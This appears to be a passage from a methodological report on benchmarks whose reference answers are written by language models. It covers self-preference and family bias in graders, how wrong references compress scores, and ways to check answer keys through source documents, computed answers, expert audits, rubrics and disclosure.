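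*Silencer* also proves that self-labelling raises scores on average or leaves them unchanged, regardless of which answers are correct. If a model gives answer y with probability q(y), two of its attempts agree with probability Σ q(y)². Averaged over a group of models, this probability is at least as high as a model's agreement with labels from a randomly chosen member of the group. Suppose one model answers 5 to the leap-year question 90% of the time and 4 otherwise, and another does the reverse. Each matches its own labels 82% of the time and the other's 18%.

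BenchBench gives weaker evidence that the advantage extends to a whole family of models. The table shows Zheng and colleagues' results for computer science questions in English. The advantage is a family's accuracy on questions its own model wrote, minus its accuracy on questions written by the other families' models.

| Family | Own-family advantage | Average score of all models on its questions |
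|---|---|---|
| GPT | +2.6 points | 89.6% |
| Gemini | +1.8 | 90.7% |
| Doubao | +1.5 | 89.4% |
| Llama | +1.0 | 90.2% |
| DeepSeek | +0.7 | 88.2% |
| Grok | +0.2 | 88.0% |
| Qwen | −3.1 | 84.6% |
| Claude | −9.1 | 85.7% |

Zheng and colleagues warn that such gaps can arise because a family writes harder or easier questions. The two families with negative gaps wrote the hardest questions. Qwen's were about four points harder than the other families' average, which could explain its whole gap, but Claude's were only about three points harder. Filtering also removed questions that a model had flagged for wrong references. If 3% of the remaining references were wrong, and a family matched those 50 percentage points more often than the other models did, its advantage would be only 1.5 points.

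A difference of 50 points would be unusual for two models that only share a developer. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, pairs of models on one leaderboard chose the same wrong option 60% of the time when both were wrong. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, sharing a developer added about two points to this rate, and about seven on a second leaderboard. But two closely related Llama models chose the same wrong option on 97% of the questions they both got wrong. Excluding only the model that wrote the reference answers could therefore still leave its closest relatives with an advantage.

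Models from different companies also share errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77 over 568 questions. Some correlation is unavoidable, because a surprising event makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction, but the paper gives a typical range of only 0.1 to 0.3 for people. If rival models match a wrong reference about as often as models from the family that wrote it, the ranking suffers less, but the agreement makes the wrong reference harder to find.

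### Do graders favour their own family?

A model might score higher because of the grader as well as the references. This effect is hard to measure because a grader may rate its own family's answers higher when they are better, a problem that *Who Judges Matters* (2026) calls quality confounding. One solution is to compare a grader's rating of an answer with other graders' ratings of the same answer.

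*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) used this method for medical questions and found that every grader ranked its own answer higher than outside graders did. This was true even of a Qwen model whose answers came first in fewer than 1% of judgments. Graders favoured answers from their own model family about as much as their own answers. Hiding the models' names removed only about 8% of the bias, so most of it must come from the text itself. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found self-preference even when graders followed a detailed rubric, and more of it when the grader recognised the output as its own.

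Other measurements found that graders had little or no preference for their own model family. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) subtracted both human ratings and those of graders from other families, and found a remaining preference of at most 0.035 standard deviations in either direction, which is consistent with chance. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, found no strong tendency for leading models to pass their own family's responses. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Gemma and Llama graders favoured smaller models from their own families by 3.8 and 2.6 points, while a Qwen grader marked models from its own family down by 2.8.

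These studies cover different tasks, and the size of the bias depends on the task and the grader. It may also depend on whether the grader has a reference answer. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026), which tested models that handle both images and text, found that references significantly affected Gemini 2.5 Pro's self-preference in most cases. A bias measured without references may therefore be larger or smaller when the grader has them.

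### The ceiling effect

When a reference is wrong, a model loses a mark for being right. If t is the share of these faulty items that a model really answers correctly, the error in its total score is

observed score − true score = K(p − t)

A weak model that often repeats the reference's mistakes scores too high, while a strong model that avoids them scores too low. The following example uses K = 10% and assumes that each question has one correct answer.

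| Model | Accuracy on sound items | Right despite wrong reference | Matches wrong reference | True score | Observed score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older | 70% | 20% | 50% | 65% | 68% |
| Newer | 90% | 60% | 20% | 87% | 83% |
| Perfect | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% | 90% |

The newer model's lead over the older one shrinks from 22 points to 15. A perfect model can't score above 90%, but a model that repeated the references, including their mistakes, would score 100%.

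*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* scored models using another model's answers as the key, and repeated this with leading models from several companies. Each key gave stronger models too low a score and weaker models too high a score, especially those from the same company as the model that supplied the answers.

The effect grows over time because models improve while the stored references stay the same. A newer model answers more of the faulty items correctly, so it loses more marks on them. The leading models' scores on the sound items also get closer together. If two models score 98% and 97% on those items, the first falls behind overall at K = 10% if it matches the wrong references just over nine percentage points less often than the second.

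### What a high correlation can hide

Benchmark builders often defend a generated benchmark by showing that its scores correlate with those from a human-made one. Yuan and colleagues report that 12 models' scores on BenchMaker correlated at 0.967 with their scores on MMLU-Pro, 0.958 with those on the common-sense test HellaSwag, and 0.935 with those on MATH. These results are good evidence that BenchMaker can separate strong models from weak ones.

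These results are much weaker evidence about how models of similar ability would rank. Ten of the 12 models had about seven billion parameters or fewer, but the 12 ranged in ability from the early Vicuna 7B to the much stronger Qwen-Plus. A wide spread of ability makes a high correlation easier to reach. If the models' scores had a standard deviation of 15 points, a correlation of 0.967 would still leave a typical error of nearly four points when predicting one benchmark's score from the other. Among models whose abilities had a standard deviation of only three points, the same error would reduce the correlation to about 0.62.

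Later results with other models were lower. In the *Silencer* experiments, Yuan and colleagues used seven models to write BenchMaker benchmarks and compared groups drawn from 16 models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. The average correlations were 0.79 for MATH, 0.68 for MMLU-Pro and 0.65 for HellaSwag. These benchmarks had a tenth as many questions per subject, so chance explains some of the drop. Some of the models also showed signs of having seen the human-made questions during training, which would distort the comparison by affecting their scores on those questions.

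A correlation can also rise while the answer key gets worse. When Yuan and colleagues added steps to make BenchMaker's mathematics questions harder, the correlation with MATH rose from 0.838 to 0.935, even though the quality score fell. The harder questions separated the models better, and this outweighed any extra errors. The original 12 models were also a poor test of family effects, because GPT-4o mini wrote the questions and the only other OpenAI model in the group was GPT-3.5 Turbo.

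## How can a builder check these answers or make them more reliable?

If every candidate contains the same mistake, sampling more of them won't expose it. A builder needs another source of information, such as a document, a dataset, a program or a person who knows the subject. Each of these takes extra work and helps with only some questions.

### Giving the writer a source document

A builder can give the model that writes the reference answers a document that the tested models don't see. Finding an answer in a text is easier than recalling it, so this model should make fewer mistakes than the tested ones.

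*YourBench* (Shashidhar, Fourier and colleagues, 2025) cuts documents into passages and gives a model one passage at a time, with a summary of the whole document. The model writes questions and answers, and quotes the words that support each answer. A program then finds the stretch of the passage closest to each quotation and scores the match as twice the length of the matching text, divided by the combined length of the quotation and that stretch. If both are 100 characters long and 90 characters match, the score is 0.90. The program keeps a question and its answer only if the quotations' average score is above 0.85.

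This catches invented quotations, but a real quotation may not support the answer. For the leap-year question, a model could accurately quote a textbook's statement that leap years come every four years and still answer 5.

Twenty annotators rated 2,000 of the questions, with three ratings per question, and found about 85% of them valid. A valid question was clear, sensible and answerable from the passage. The criteria didn't include whether the stored answer was right, so the 85% doesn't measure the answer key's accuracy.

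Shashidhar and colleagues also used Wikipedia pages to recreate seven MMLU subjects for less than $15. Ranked by average score across the subjects, eight models finished in the same order as on the original questions, but the gaps between them shrank. Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 7B were about six points apart on the original questions and half a point apart on the new ones. In social science, six of the eight models scored 83% to 92% on the original questions but 49% to 52% on the new ones. The researchers attribute the lower scores to harder questions. Faulty questions or wrong reference answers could produce the same pattern, because they limit how high any model can score.

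In *Grounding Generative Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora*, Majurski and Matuszek (2025) had the open model gpt-oss-120b write questions and answers from textbooks in six subjects, then reviewed 20 items per subject themselves. Of the 120 items, 111 had a well-formed question and a correct answer. The other nine (7.5%, with a 95% interval of about 4% to 14%) were faulty.

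The audit of BenchMaker found the same rate, 7.5%, for questions that a model wrote without any document. The two audits covered different models and types of question, so the matching rates don't show whether documents help. Neither study tested this by having a model write the same questions with and without a document.

Working from a document also creates a new kind of fault, in which an item depends on text that the test-taker will never see. About half of the nine faulty items had this problem. One asked about protective films on metals "based on the descriptions provided". The reviewers also rejected its answer because it said the film on stainless steel was chromium oxide, while the textbook says only "an oxide layer". The film is chromium oxide, so the model had added a true fact from memory. Sixteen of the 120 items lacked full support in the text, often for this reason. A builder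 who relies on the document to catch the model's mistakes can't accept unsupported additions just because they look right.

An average run with GPT-4.1, the most expensive model in the study, cost about $16, split evenly between writing the questions and testing models on them. Majurski and Matuszek say the method isn't yet suitable for testing the strongest models.

### Giving the writer better tools

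In *GISAgentBench*, Pothuri, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Fable 5, the model that wrote the reference solutions, tools that the tested models lacked. The benchmark's 349 tasks involve maps and spatial data, such as finding how much of the area around each census tract is parkland. The tested models can use only a fixed set of 128 operations, while Claude Fable 5 could also read the data directly and run any Python code. It used Python to work out and check the expected result, and it built a solution from the 128 operations to produce the stored file. If the two results differ, at least one is wrong. But the same model produced both, so if it misread the task, both could be wrong in the same way.

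Pothuri and colleagues excluded Fable 5 from the test so that it wouldn't be graded against its own answers. But they tested a closely related model, Claude Opus 4.6, which came second, solving 29.5% of the tasks to Gemini 3.1 Pro's 32.7%.

Experts were still needed even with better tools. Three specialists traced every reference solution by hand and found mistakes in solutions that had run without error messages. Some had measured distances in degrees, and others had calculated slopes from elevation data in the wrong coordinate system. The paper doesn't count these mistakes, so it doesn't show how much the review helped.

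Some references may still be wrong. Of 1,381 failed attempts, 190 (13.8%) were on tasks that every model failed in a similar way. Pothuri and colleagues say this pattern "points at the task rather than the agent". If all six models failed each of these tasks, there are about 32 of them, or 9% of the benchmark. Some of them could have correct references and just be very hard.

### Computing the answer

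A builder can avoid a model's factual mistakes altogether by computing the answers with a program. In *DOUBTBENCH*, by Ahuja, Dwivedi and Kurmi (2027), a program chooses hidden values, computes the answer, and then writes the question. A similar program for counting leap years would pick 1896 and 1912, apply the calendar rule to get 4, and insert the two years into a question. It could produce thousands of variants at almost no cost.

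People still have to design each type of task and write the code that answers it. Ahuja and colleagues used 33 types to generate 6,400 tasks. A bug in one type could make about 200 answers wrong, so their validation includes working out each answer again with an independent method.

In *The Era by Eon Benchmark*, Gruenbaum, Porat and colleagues (2026) start with the questions and compute the answers last. Their software generates a fictional company with customers, sales and support tickets, and stores its records in imitations of products such as Salesforce and Slack. Code then computes the answer to each question from the finished records. For some questions, the software also adds records that meet all but one of the conditions, so that a model that ignores a condition gets the wrong total.

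A question can be unfair even if its reference answer was computed correctly. One early question required matching phone calls to customers by an internal code that the products never show to users. The builders found this problem by checking that they could retrieve every fact through the same tools the tested models use. They also search for ties, questions that contain their own answer, and decimal answers without a stated tolerance.

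Code can supply part of an answer key even when a model writes the questions. For *TimeSage-MT*, by Kong, Yao and colleagues (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 wrote conversations about real data from fields such as energy and healthcare, and code computed the figures that the tested models should report. The items then went through 46 automatic checks, a model review and a human review. The benchmark also scores the quality of the analysis and of any decision based on it, but code can't compute those scores, so GPT-5.4 assigns them.

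These methods require an answer that appears in a document or follows from data or a rule, so they don't work for most questions that ask for advice, interpretation or creative writing. Pothuri and colleagues left out map design because no program could score it against a stored file. For the bread dough question, a builder can use a textbook to confirm that gluten traps the gas, but not to decide whether an answer that leaves out gluten is complete.

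### Sending difficult cases to experts

When answers have to come from people, a builder can save money by showing them only the doubtful items. *MCP-AgentBench* (Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2025) did this for 600 requests that require software tools. A model attempted each request five times, and a judge decided which attempts passed. Experts saw a request only if all five attempts failed (a pass rate below 20%). They corrected the request, improved an answer or wrote a new one.

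A single mistake by the judge can therefore prevent the experts from seeing a bad answer. Suppose all five attempts are wrong, and the judge accepts each wrong answer 10% of the time. If its mistakes are independent, the chance that it accepts at least one is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%.

A stricter rule could send a request to experts unless all five attempts pass and agree. That would catch more errors, but not those that all five attempts and the judge share. Such errors can be common. When GPT-4.1's samples largely agreed on GPQA-Diamond questions, the majority answer was wrong about half the time. The agreed answers therefore need a random check too, which Guo and colleagues don't describe.

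Their results suggest that it would have been worthwhile. Claude 3.7 Sonnet helped to build the benchmark but scored at most 53.0% against the stored answers. Experts had rewritten some of the answers to hard questions, and other answers may be out of date because they describe information that changes. Some could also be wrong.

In a separate test of the grader, three experts each spent about 2.5 minutes per item deciding whether 60 of Claude's answers were acceptable. At that speed, one person could check a random sample of 100 stored answers in just over four hours, although finding the right answers from scratch would take longer.

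Suppose a judge accepts 800 of 1,000 references and experts correct the other 200. The experts also check a random 100 of the accepted references and find three errors. The best estimate is that 3% of the 800, or 24 references, were wrong, and correcting the three leaves about 21. The 95% interval for the number wrong before correction is roughly 8 to 68, so a larger check would be useful.

### How many answers to audit

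If a share e of the references is wrong, the chance of finding no errors in n random checks is (1 − e)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest error rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean audit:

e = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If an audit of 150 references finds no errors, the upper limit on the error rate is 2%. If more than 2% of the references were wrong, there would be less than a 5% chance of finding no errors. The limit rises quickly if the audit finds any errors.

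| References checked | No errors found | One error | Two errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | 9.1% | 12.1% |
| 150 | 2.0% | 3.1% | 4.1% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% | 2.1% |

Each figure is an upper limit on the error rate with 95% confidence. The limits apply only to random samples, and only to errors that the checkers would notice. If checkers notice 80% of wrong answers, a limit of 2.0% becomes 2.5%.

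A benchmark can report the limit next to its scores:

- Model A scored 78.0% on 1,000 questions (95% interval 75.4% to 80.6%).
- A random audit of 150 references found no errors, so at most 2.0% are wrong (95% confidence).

If 2% of the references are wrong, matching those references can give one model a lead of at most two points over another. If Model A scored 78.0% and Model B scored 75.0%, wrong references alone couldn't explain the three-point lead, though chance still could. If Model B scored 77.0% instead, either wrong references or chance could explain the one-point lead.

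Even with an accurate answer key, a benchmark with too few questions may not reliably separate models. Gruenbaum and colleagues tested nine models on 33 questions with computed answers. Claude Opus 4.8 came first with 76.8%, but its 95% interval ran from 61.6% to 90.9%. Only three of the 36 pairs of models differed by more than chance could easily explain.

### Storing several answers or a rubric

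Some references are faulty because they leave out other right answers. For short answers, the builder can store a list of acceptable ones. A list wouldn't have worked for one item that Majurski and Matuszek rejected. It asked for an equation with a particular property, and its reference gave only one of the infinitely many equations that have it. A program that tests for the property could accept any of them.

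Acceptable long answers are harder to list than short ones. The builder could store several complete references, but Shi and colleagues found that graders did worse with three references in a prompt than with one. Grading against each reference separately avoids this problem but takes more grading calls.

A rubric replaces the reference with a list of weighted criteria, as in DRACO. For the bread dough question, it might give 5 points for the gas from the yeast and 3 for the gluten. An answer that explains only the gas would score 5 out of 8, or 63%. The rubric shows which points an answer needs and doesn't penalise other true statements.

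In *Rubricon*, Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026) tested whether merging improves rubrics. GPT-5.1 wrote five draft rubrics for each task, and the researchers either pooled all the criteria or started from one draft and refined it. They used each rubric to rank eight models' answers, then measured how closely that ranking matched the ranking from an expert's rubric. The table gives the average rank correlation on four benchmarks.

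| Rubric | Correlation with expert rubrics | Criteria per task |
|---|---|---|
| One selected draft | 0.364 | 20.6 |
| All five drafts pooled | 0.402 | 103.2 |
| Refined in two rounds | 0.428 | 32.3 |

Pooling helped, perhaps because the pooled rubric keeps duplicates, so a criterion that appears in all five drafts counts five times, as in a vote. But a grader has to check about 103 criteria for every answer, and refinement did better with fewer than a third as many.

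Most of the improvement in the first round came from testing the rubric on answers. Adding missing criteria from the other four drafts lowered the correlation slightly, from 0.364 to 0.362. The researchers then had a model write deliberately poor answers and added criteria for the flaws the rubric missed, which raised the correlation to 0.388. Looking for gaps in answers written to satisfy the whole rubric raised it to 0.395. Finally, they removed criteria that an evasive answer could meet, or that a weak model met more often than a strong one, which raised it to 0.408.

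Even after the second round, the correlation with the experts' ranking was 0.428, so many answers were still in a different order. The method may also favour a particular style, because GPT-5.1 both wrote the rubrics and supplied the strong-model answers that helped decide which criteria stayed. Tkachenko and colleagues recommend that experts always review the finished rubrics.

They also tried comparing models' answers with an expert's answer and turning the differences into criteria. The new criteria tended to require the expert's particular choices, which could penalise other valid answers. A single merged reference could cause the same problem for any question with several good answers.

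### What a benchmark paper should disclose

Readers can't judge a model-written answer key without knowing how the builder made it.

| Disclose | Why readers need it |
|---|---|
| The exact models that wrote, judged, merged and graded the answers | To see which tested models are the same or closely related |
| The number of candidates and the temperature | To repeat the sampling and see how varied it was |
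| The full prompts | To see how the models handled contradictions, missing details and length |
| The candidates and the judge's notes | To trace an error to the step that caused it |
| The number of discarded questions, with reasons | To see whether the builder removed the hardest questions |
| The audit's sample, method and errors found | To calculate a limit on the error rate |

In the audit report, the builder should also state whether the checkers saw the reference before answering and whether the sample was random. If experts reviewed only some of the items, readers need to know how many they reviewed and how many they didn't. Guo and colleagues report the five attempts and the 20% threshold, but not how many of the 600 requests went to experts, so readers can't tell how many of the stored answers a person has checked.

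Pothuri and colleagues give a fuller account of how they chose their tasks. They started with about 110,000 forum threads. Automatic filters and two rounds of screening by a model cut these to 27,000, then 6,000, then 2,000, and further checks left 349 tasks. They also published the filters and screening prompts, so another team can check whether the selection favoured questions that are easy for a model to understand.
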